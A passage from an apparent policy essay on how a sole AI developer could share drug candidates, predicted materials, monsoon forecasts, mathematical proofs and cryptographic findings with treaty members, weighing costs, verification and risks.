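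OpenAI has published similar figures for proteins. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes small proteins that a general-purpose model designed to bind to five human proteins involved in disease. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, the laboratory company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding. Over half of these hits were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for another, TrkA. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares this hit rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different targets.

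GPT-6.2 did better when it started from existing antibodies. It rewrote the parts that bind to their targets, and 128 of 182 versions in one set and 179 of 272 in another still bound. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed only the shapes, while one specialised program wrote the amino-acid sequences and two others selected which designs to test.

Someone who received the 322 designs as files would have to make and test about nine of them to find one that binds. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug, and OpenAI has published no data on how tightly the proteins bind, whether they do anything useful once attached, or whether they are toxic.

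### The steps between a candidate and a medicine

Estimates of the total cost of a new drug vary widely. *Precision oncology in the age of AI* says it frequently exceeds $1 billion, and *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, from Insilico, says more than $2 billion. Estimates depend heavily on whether they include failed drugs and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

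A breakdown by step is more useful here. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Paul, Mytelka and colleagues at Eli Lilly compiled one from the records of large drug companies, including their own. The costs are in 2008 dollars, and general inflation since then would add about half. The last column follows 100 candidates ready for animal tests.

| Step | Cost per drug tested | Time | Share that pass | Left out of 100 |
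|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and other safety tests | $5 million | 1 year | 69% | 69 |
| Phase 1: safety, usually in healthy volunteers | $15 million | 1.5 years | 54% | 37 |
| Phase 2: first evidence of benefit in patients | $40 million | 2.5 years | 34% | 13 |
| Phase 3: large trials against a placebo or existing drug | $150 million | 2.5 years | 70% | 9 |
| Application to regulators | $40 million | 1.5 years | 91% | 8 |

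Manufacturing is a further cost. A contract factory can make a small molecule such as rentosertib fairly cheaply, but protein drugs usually have to be produced in living cells, and the facilities for this can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI may improve these odds. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1 and about 40% passed phase 2. At those rates, about 15 of the 100 candidates would become medicines instead of eight. But the phase 2 figure comes from only about ten drugs and is close to the usual one. A larger gain in phase 1 makes sense, because software can learn to avoid molecules that dissolve badly or damage the liver, while phase 2 tests whether blocking the target helps sick people at all, which biologists often don't know beforehand.

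### What 100 free candidates are worth to two countries

Suppose the sole developer gives every member state the same 100 drug candidates, ready for animal tests. If the companies in a member state with a large drug industry took all 100 forward, they would spend about $5.3 billion over nine years, by the figures in the table, and end up with about eight medicines. Finding 100 candidates by ordinary methods would have cost them another $1.8 billion, so the gift saves them about a quarter of the total and several years of work.

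That saving shrinks as AI design gets cheaper. Insilico sells an AI system, PandaOmics, that is probably too narrow for the ban to cover. A country whose companies can generate decent drug candidates for a few million dollars each won't give up much for a free list of them, unless the sole developer's candidates are much more likely to succeed in patients.

The second member has no drug companies and spends $50 million a year on medical research. Animal tests on ten of the candidates would use that whole budget. The expected cost of one approved medicine, including failures, is about $650 million, or 13 years of the budget. The list is therefore worth almost nothing to this country, but it could afford to use a finished medicine. If one of the eight cured a disease with 200,000 cases a year there, and a course of tablets cost $20 to make, the country could treat everyone for $4 million a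 year.

The second country has no rights it could sell to a foreign company, because every other member has the same list.

This problem affects the richer country too. Once the sole developer publishes a molecule's structure, the molecule is no longer new and nobody can patent it. A company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on trials might then see rivals sell cheap copies. US regulators give some protection by not letting makers of copies rely on the original company's trial data for a newly approved molecule, but this lasts only five years, compared with a patent's 20-year term. Publication makes a protein structure more useful, but it could deter every company from developing a drug candidate.

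The sole developer could instead patent each molecule and license it to a single company or state, but it would then have to choose who gets which candidate rather than giving every member a copy.

### GNoME's 380,000 crystals

Materials have no equivalent of clinical trials, so a list of designs for them might be worth more than a list of drug candidates. Google DeepMind published a very large list of predicted materials in 2023. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a program that looks for new inorganic crystals, such as those used in battery electrodes and semiconductors. GNoME makes variations on known crystals, for example by swapping one element for another, and uses a neural network to estimate the energy of each. It then checks the best ones with a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics and trains the network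 on the results.

A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds of the same elements has a lower energy, since it would otherwise tend to break down into that mixture. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with previously known materials. About 380,000 remained stable when the team also compared the new crystals with one another. Outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, equal to about 0.2% of the 380,000. Those laboratories weren't using GNoME's predictions, so the matches are evidence that its predictions can be right, but not that it helped anyone make a material.

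The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined part of the list. 404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI* reports that they judged none of the entries they sampled to be at once credible, new and useful. They had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds", although they expected that the full list contained some. They also objected to the word "material", which they would reserve for substances with some demonstrated use. Nature adds that over 18,000 of the compounds contain very scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them unlikely to be of practical use.

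Their most serious objection, quoted in The Stack's *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading*, is about how the atoms are arranged. In many real crystals, two similar metals are scattered at random over the same positions. The calculation needs a definite place for every atom, so GNoME lists ordered versions. A laboratory that tried to make one might well get the scattered version, which could be a compound that chemists have known for decades.

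DeepMind told The Register that it stood by all the paper's claims, according to Silicon Republic. A summary of The Register's article, *Boffins deem Google DeepMind's material discoveries shallow*, adds that, according to DeepMind, laboratories have since made many of the crystals. This answers the doubts about stability better than the doubts about usefulness. *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases* describes later calls to retract the paper because many of the supposedly new crystals duplicate known ones.

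The critics examined only a small part of the list, and a list this long could be valuable even if few of its entries are useful. If one crystal in 10,000 were useful, there would be 38 of them. But someone would have to find those 38, and GNoME provides neither a recipe for making a crystal nor measurements of its properties.

### The A-Lab's attempt to make predicted compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to remove the first of these obstacles with a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients, and robots mixed the powders and heated them. The A-Lab then measured the product's X-ray diffraction pattern, and another program compared it with the pattern expected for the target compound.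 If less than half of the product was the target, the A-Lab tried another recipe. The paper reports that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The team chose the targets from public calculations that it had cross-checked with DeepMind's.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The software had often matched patterns poorly. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known compound with its metals scattered at random, which is consistent with Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism of GNoME. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

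That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did carry out hundreds of steps without help, but it doesn't show that the compounds were new. The episode also bears on whether recipients can check what they get. The designers' own automated check was wrong, and outsiders discovered this because they knew how to read the data and the team had published it.

Microsoft's program MatterGen designs materials to have chosen properties. It proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that should have a stiffness under compression of 200 gigapascals. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a partner laboratory in Shenzhen made the compound and measured 169 gigapascals, fairly close to the prediction. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that a 1972 paper had already described the compound in its disordered form.

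GNoME is closer to output-only sharing than the AlphaFold database in one respect, because DeepMind released the predicted crystals but not the trained model. In October 2024 Meta went further and published *Open Materials 2024*, a collection of over 110 million quantum calculations, together with models trained on it that anyone could download. Laboratories working on a particular battery or catalyst want predictions about their own compounds, which may not be on a published list, just as the AlphaFold database couldn't help a chemist with a new molecule.

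### When to hand the product over, and who pays

A sole developer could hand over a drug at any stage in the table. Each further step it pays for makes the drug more valuable and more likely to succeed. A candidate ready for animal tests has an 8% chance of becoming a medicine. The chance rises to 22% after phase 1 and 64% after phase 2. The expected cost of the remaining steps, per approved medicine, falls from $650 million to about $460 million after phase 1 and $280 million after phase 2. A drug that has passed phase 3 needs only about $44 million more and a factory to make it.

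Non-profit developers have already done something similar with molecules that cost them nothing to find. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), founded in 2003, searched old company archives for a treatment for sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that usually kills if untreated, and found fexinidazole, which the German company Hoechst had abandoned in the 1980s. DNDi ran the trials, including one with 394 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. The French company Sanofi handled the regulatory application and makes the tablets. European regulators gave a positive opinion in 2018, 13 years after DNDi found the drug. DNDi puts the cost of development at about €55 million.

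So a poor country without a drug industry can benefit from an unfinished molecule if an organisation completes its development. Development can also be far cheaper than the figures in the table. But the €55 million covers one success and leaves out much of what Sanofi contributed, and trials can be small when a disease has no good alternative treatment. DNDi relies on governments and foundations for funding and took 15 years to produce its first entirely new drug, fexinidazole, so an organisation like it could not take on 100 candidates.

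The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), which DNDi helped to set up, split the costs differently. It paid for and ran the phase 3 trial of zoliflodacin, a gonorrhoea drug from the American company Entasis, with 930 patients in five countries. In return it received the rights in more than 160 countries, most of them poor or middle-income, while Entasis kept the rights in rich markets. American regulators approved the drug in December 2025. A sole developer could use the same split, with companies financing the trials of drugs that rich patients will pay for.

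It would have to pay for the rest itself, including some drugs that rich countries need. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, so sales are poor. The American company Achaogen won approval for one in 2018 and was bankrupt within a year. Phare Bio, another non-profit, is now trying to improve the two MIT antibiotics enough for further testing.

Taking all 100 candidates to approval would cost about $590 million a year over nine years, or perhaps $900 million a year in today's money. Split among 100 members, that averages $9 million a year each, which seems affordable for states that are also financing the world's most advanced AI laboratory. Time, trial sites and patients are likely to be scarcer than money. If medicines were the treaty's main reward, members would receive little in its first decade, when they would be most tempted to leave.

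Countries without a drug industry should receive a finished medicine and the right to make or import it, though some will also want to manufacture it themselves. Countries with a drug industry could take over development after phase 2 trials, which give the first evidence of whether the drug works. For materials, it would similarly be useful to give members a tested recipe, a sample and measurements of the material's properties, since few of them could search through 380,000 predicted crystals for one worth making.

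The sole developer also shouldn't be the only judge of its drugs. If members' hospitals ran the late-stage trials, their doctors would see the evidence in their own patients and gain some of the skills the next drug will require.

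## AI monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Unlike a drug candidate, a rain forecast is ready to use, and a farmer can act on it with little more than a phone. Forecasts should therefore be among the easiest AI outputs to share with poor countries. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers. But forecasts soon expire, so recipients keep needing new ones.

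### The 2025 programme

Much of India's farming depends on the monsoon, a single rainy season of about four months. Farmers who sow too early can lose money, because the first heavy rain may be followed by a dry spell that kills the seedlings. The India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, has long forecast when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the southern tip of the country. But that date is a poor predictor of when the monsoon will reach the rest of India, as Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*.

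A team led from the University of Chicago made the new forecasts with two models that anyone can download. Google's NeuralGCM calculates the large-scale movement of air with the equations of physics and uses a neural network for smaller processes. AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), relies entirely on patterns learned from past weather. The team blended the two models' rainfall predictions with more than a century of Indian rain-gauge records. The blend gave the probability that lasting rain would begin in each of the next four weeks, for squares of land roughly 200 km wide. The ministry sent the results weekly by text message in 13 states.

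The old records mattered because farmers already know something about the monsoon. If lasting rain has usually begun in an area by 26 June but hasn't this year, the historical dates alone give a 9% chance that it will begin in the following week. Accounting for the delay raises the chance to 42%. A farmer could reach much the same estimate by looking at the sky and remembering earlier years. Aitken and colleagues decided that a forecast was worth sending only if it beat this updated estimate. Beyond one week ahead, the AI models alone did not beat it, but the blend did.

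### Accuracy in past seasons and in 2025

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose the models. They compared forecasts of past seasons from six AI models and ECMWF's main physics-based model with each area's average onset date. In central India from 2019 to 2024, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about two days closer to the true date than the average was. At 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than the average. Because six seasons is a very small sample, the team also tested the downloadable models on the years 1965 to 1978, which were not in their training data.

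Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was best on every measure and that the sample was too small for a definite ranking. They chose NeuralGCM and AIFS partly for practical reasons, since Google DeepMind's GenCast also did well but needed about 100 times as much computing. The university's own announcement, *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, goes further and says that NeuralGCM and AIFS consistently outperformed the other models.

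Aitken and colleagues scored the blend by the average squared gap between its probabilities and what happened. From 2000 to 2024, this error was 5% to 10% smaller than with historical dates alone, over all four weeks. One week ahead, the error was about 15% smaller than with the updated estimate. These figures may slightly overstate the improvement, since the team used the same years to choose the blend. In the older seasons, the gains were smaller and lasted three weeks instead of four.

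The 2025 season was a good test because it was odd. The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. A farmer who relied on news from Kerala would have expected early rain. The forecasts predicted the pause, and their error was about 20% smaller than the historical dates' error. The blend was roughly as accurate as in a normal year, but the historical dates were unusually inaccurate.

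These scores exclude seven of the 28 squares, where lasting rain began before the first message went out. *The rains are coming* (Marcou, 2026) states that farmers received a correct forecast four weeks in advance, but this can't be true for that quarter of the area.

In later telephone surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026). The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers change their plans every year for many reasons.

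### The Telangana experiment

An earlier randomised experiment, described in J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, gives better evidence of what farmers do with an onset forecast. Researchers divided 250 villages in the southern state of Telangana into three groups. In 100 villages, 497 households received a forecast about 40 days before the monsoon. In another 50, 248 households received insurance against a late monsoon. In the remaining 100, 495 households received neither. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, not from the AI models the ministry later used. In tests on the past 50 years, it was right about 73% of the time.

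The forecast was for an average year. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain, and they cultivated 22% less land than similar farmers in the villages that received nothing. Some also seem to have put more effort into businesses outside farming. Farmers who had expected late rain, and so got good news, cultivated 21% more land and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Farmers whose expectations already matched the forecast changed little. Across the whole group, spending on food rose by 7% per person.

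The effects on profits are much less certain, partly because severe floods hit the area. The estimates have also changed between versions of the study. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) put the increase in land after good news at 15% in an earlier summary, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*. They also found that insurance led farmers to invest more, mainly those who wrongly expected an early monsoon. Insurance protected these farmers from the cost of their mistake but, unlike the forecast, did not help them avoid it.

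The 38 million text messages may not have had the same effects. In Telangana, researchers delivered the forecast in person. It turned out to be very accurate, so the experiment can't show what happens to farmers, or to their trust, in the one year in four when such a forecast is wrong.

### Expiry and trust

The 2025 monsoon forecast was no longer useful by August of that year. Because farmers need a new forecast each year, a supplier, unlike the owners of the AlphaFold database, can take the benefit away from people who already rely on it. GPS, another continuous service, has the same weakness. If the sole developer cut off a state that could still run NeuralGCM on a desktop computer, the state would lose only the difference in accuracy between the developer's forecasts and NeuralGCM's. It would lose far more if it had closed its own weather service while relying on the developer's forecasts.

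However, recipients can compare each forecast with the weather. In 2026 IMD predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, give or take four days. It arrived about five days after that margin ended, and the Deccan Chronicle editorial *Monsoon* (2026) criticized IMD within the week.

A single farmer is slow to learn whether a forecast is reliable, because the monsoon begins only once a year. A worthless forecast that is right half the time still has a 19% chance of being right in at least four years out of five. A weather service can learn faster by checking many districts and, above all, by running the model on past seasons, which it can do only if it has the model. Masiwal and colleagues had this problem with FuXi-S2S, whose developers had published some old forecasts but not the program. Only three of the seasons those forecasts covered were outside the model's training data.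 The model did well on simple measures but badly on probabilities, and the team couldn't tell whether the bad results came from the small sample or from a fault in the model.

States that received only forecasts from the sole developer would be in the same position. The developer could send them forecasts for past seasons, but they would have to trust its claim that the model had not been trained on data from those years. India could avoid this problem by keeping some of its rainfall records secret and testing the forecasts against them.

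### International rules for sharing weather data

Countries have shared weather observations for more than a century because each needs the others' measurements. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency to which nearly every state belongs, adopted its current data policy in 2021. Members must exchange "core" data, including basic observations and global forecasts from designated centres, free and without restrictions. They should also exchange "recommended" data, but may attach conditions. The WMO cannot punish a member that withholds data, so the system depends mainly on members needing each other's data.

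Weather agencies also share finished forecasts. The WMO's cyclone centre in New Delhi, which IMD runs, sends warnings to countries around the Bay of Bengal and the Arabian Sea, including Pakistan. ECMWF, which 35 countries support, opened its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts in October 2025 for anyone to use, even commercially, although it still charges for delivering large volumes.

ECMWF is in some ways a small, peaceful version of the sole developer, because states pay for one excellent laboratory and all receive its results. But its members Britain, France and Germany still run their own global forecasting models. Mutual need would also protect recipients less under an AI monopoly. Weather forecasters everywhere need India's observations, but a laboratory that designs drugs or proves theorems may need nothing from most of its members.

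### Countries that run the models themselves

India had access to free European forecasts, and in 2025 it had a foreign team willing to tailor them, but it still moved the work to its own institutions. Agri Times reports that the government told parliament in March 2026 that it would use "in-house solutions", combining the AI approach with models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology. In May, IMD launched its own system. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the system issues onset forecasts every Wednesday for 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions of districts, in 15 states and one union territory. According to Outlook Business, the minister responsible gave its error margin as about four days, a figure that is hard to interpret without the share of forecasts that fall within it.

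Independence was probably not the only motive, since blocks are much smaller than the squares used in 2025 and forecasting the monsoon is IMD's job. Still, India's wider choices also suggest that it wants independence. The Ministry of Earth Sciences' *Parliament Question* (2026) lists four foreign AI models that a government centre runs on its own supercomputer: GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, FourCastNet from NVIDIA, and Pangu-Weather from the Chinese company Huawei. India seems very unlikely to rely on daily forecasts from Huawei's servers, but it can run a downloaded copy of the model without the risk of someone switching it off.

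In the 1980s the United States sold India a Cray supercomputer for monsoon forecasting, but a less powerful one than India wanted, because it feared that India would use the computer for nuclear weapons research. India then set up a programme to build its own supercomputers.

Other countries are making similar choices. The American weather agency NOAA has adapted GraphCast for its own forecasts. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* describes training meteorologists to use AI models, with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria as partners. When a model is this cheap to run, even fairly poor countries seem to want to run it themselves.

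A country with a copy of the model still depends partly on other countries, because each forecast has to start from an estimate of the current weather around the world. For the 2025 programme, NeuralGCM started from American data and AIFS from European data. The Indian government centre produces its own starting estimate for the four foreign models, but any global estimate depends on observations from other countries.

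### Harvests, markets and wars

The Telangana researchers gave the forecast to about five households per village, too few to affect crop prices. If millions of farmers learn that the season will be long and plant more cotton, the price of cotton will probably fall, and part of the benefit will go to buyers. The forecast would still prevent wasted seed, but each farmer would gain less than the experiment suggests.

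A state can profit greatly from a harvest forecast that no one else has. In the summer of 1972 the Soviet Union knew that its harvest was failing, while American officials did not know how badly. The Soviets quietly bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop at subsidised prices, and world prices then soared. Publishing a forecast to everyone at once removes this advantage. The US Department of Agriculture already prepares its main crop reports behind locked doors and releases them at a scheduled time. However, a published forecast of shortage may lead exporting countries to ban exports early.

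Forecasts of share prices would be a poor product to share with treaty members. If the sole developer announced that a $100 share would be worth $110 next week, buyers would push the price to about $110 within minutes, and almost nobody would profit. If only one state knew, it could make $10 a share at the expense of whoever sold. A public forecast that a bank will fail could cause the failure, because depositors would rush to withdraw their money.

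Even a weather forecast can be dangerous when only one side has it. In June 1944 the Allies predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel and landed in Normandy. German forecasters had few observations from the Atlantic, and several German commanders were away because they thought the weather too bad for an invasion.

Conflict forecasts are the hardest to share safely. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo already publish monthly predictions of deaths in armed conflict for each country, which can help relief agencies decide where to send supplies. A more powerful system might predict which government is about to fall or which border will be poorly defended, and a hostile neighbour could use such a forecast to plan an attack if it were published. If the laboratory kept the forecast secret, only the laboratory and perhaps its host state would have it. Recipients would also find it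 much harder to score conflict forecasts than rain forecasts. If a warning brings in peacekeepers and no war follows, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or prevented the war.

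## Mathematical proofs and weaknesses in cryptography

Mathematical proofs should be among the easiest AI outputs to share, because a computer can check them line by line and a correct proof never goes out of date. AI companies gave away hundreds of them in 2026. That year, their models found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies decided not to publish them.

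### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the papers fall into 372 groups of related results, and that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a premium subscription. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

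The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. It had warned that some results without computer-checked proofs might be wrong, and none of the three had such a proof. About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Xena is a blog run by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London.

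As DeepMind did with GNoME, OpenAI published the results and kept the model. It also chose the problems, so a mathematician who needed some other result for her own work had to prove it herself or use a different model. Answering her request would probably have been cheap. OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. At that price, a sole developer could afford to take many requests in mathematics, though it would have to watch for dangerous ones.

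### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to follow. A person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof, and a small core program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The recipient can run the test on her own computer, so she doesn't have to trust the author. Authors usually build on Lean's large shared library of verified mathematics, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives as his main reason for using Lean.

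The kernel does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would not accept a proof of that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove could go unnoticed, since Lean would correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement.

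A Lean expert can usually check a short statement against the paper quite easily, but some statements are long. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the list.

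The code may also prove less than the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader could easily assume so from "comes with Lean code". GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar gap in six papers from December. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about the shapes that a four-dimensional sphere can take. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which Lean didn't check.

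Running the check can be difficult too. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking it. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Using the producer's computer makes a check less independent, but a state could rent a similar one for perhaps ten dollars an hour. Lean has also had a bug in its kernel, so a careful recipient would run a second checker written by other people.

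These are small obstacles compared with testing a drug. A member state would need a few people who read Lean well, and it could divide the work with other members.

### What a published proof gives a country

Most proofs change little outside mathematics, often because people already act as if the theorem were true. For example, software that makes encryption keys has to find very large prime numbers. One fast test for primes is guaranteed to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved, is true. Programmers have long used a randomised version of the test instead, which is wrong so rarely that it doesn't matter, so a proof of the hypothesis would not improve their software.

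New methods can be worth much more, though often decades later. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. There are precedents. In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from measurements along lines that pass through it. CT scanners use the same mathematics, but doctors scanned the first patient only in 1971, on a machine built by a British company. Radon's paper had been available to every country for 54 years. (Allan Cormack, who shared the Nobel Prize for the scanner, hadn't seen it and had to work out the mathematics again.)

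Mathematicians disagree about how much they gain from AI proofs themselves. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm the subject by using famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. This is a serious objection to sharing answers alone. Failed attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem helped create modern number theory, and a student who receives the answer may never develop the ideas she would have needed to find it.

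The medallists owe part of their standing to solving such problems, so they are not neutral, but they aren't hostile to AI. One of them, Terence Tao, looks forward to what he calls "big mathematics". The programmer Simon Willison, drawing on an interview with Tao, explains on his blog that large groups of people and machines would divide up a problem, with people doing the creative parts (Willison 2026).

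There is also a good case for publishing results openly instead of sending them only to governments, because more people can look for mistakes and build on what is right. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see great promise in a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but fear a rushed one would do lasting damage. However, the mathematicians who are most hopeful about AI generally want to use it themselves. For example, Taylor's instructions for verifying one's own papers assume a subscription to a frontier model. Under output-only sharing, mathematicians would get the sole developer's proofs but not the model that could help with their own.

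Mathematical proofs are easy to copy, equally available to everyone and unusually easy to check. Still, governments seem unlikely to give up an AI industry in exchange for them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A few mathematical results would be very useful to a government. When a browser connects to a bank, the two agree on a secret key over a connection that others can intercept. To work out the key, an eavesdropper would have to solve a mathematical problem that seems to take far too long, though nobody has proved that it must. Someone who found a faster method could read private messages or forge digital signatures.

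On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

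According to the companies, the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The American standards agency, NIST, published the first of these standards in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the standards several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government issued its own warning on 2 December in *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, which describes no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch immediately, referring to a "significant threat"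 (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The two warnings may be compatible, since encryption that protects a shopper this year may not be good enough to protect a military secret for 20 years.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a day later that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for moving the highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography.

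Some companies also received private briefings. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his was one of them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understands that those who know the details had to promise to keep them secret. As far as the public record shows, the knowledge went to American agencies, at least one close ally and some large businesses, while most other governments learned of the discovery from a press release.

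The companies had been much more open in July, when Anthropic described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Companies seem to publish attacks only on designs that nobody yet relies on, and a sole developer could follow the same rule.

### Goldwasser's argument and the NSA's proposals

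Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, wants companies to be careful about what they disclose but not to slow down the research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of people openly trying to break it. She adds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that independent experts also think controls on the research would harm national security.

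The NSA apparently wants more control over code-breaking research that uses AI. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources said the agency may require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and wants to see significant findings first. They also said that Anthropic paused such research in October and that Google all but stopped its own in November. The Information, a technology news site, had already reported a pause at OpenAI. All three companies reportedly acted at the NSA's request. The NSA has since denied that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

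A right to see findings first would be especially valuable to an agency that also breaks codes. It could keep a weakness secret if it judged the weakness more useful against foreigners than dangerous at home. The US government has a formal process for weighing these interests, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the December weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

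### Why members can't share a secret weakness equally

A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm is worth most to someone who alone knows about it, because others will stop using the algorithm once they find out. A sole AI developer therefore has no good way to share such a discovery, unlike a protein structure, which is just as useful to a biologist when everyone else has it.

If the monopoly told only its host state about a cryptographic weakness, that state could read the other members' messages. Even a friendly host would have a large advantage in the next trade negotiation. If the monopoly told all 100 members, some would probably use the weakness against others, and it would not stay secret. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking the secret through a spy or a careless official. The chance that at least one member leaks it within a year is then about 63%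 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

If the laboratory told nobody about a weakness, every member would keep using broken cryptography, and the laboratory's staff could read members' messages. The staff would also become an obvious target for spies and pressure from the host state.

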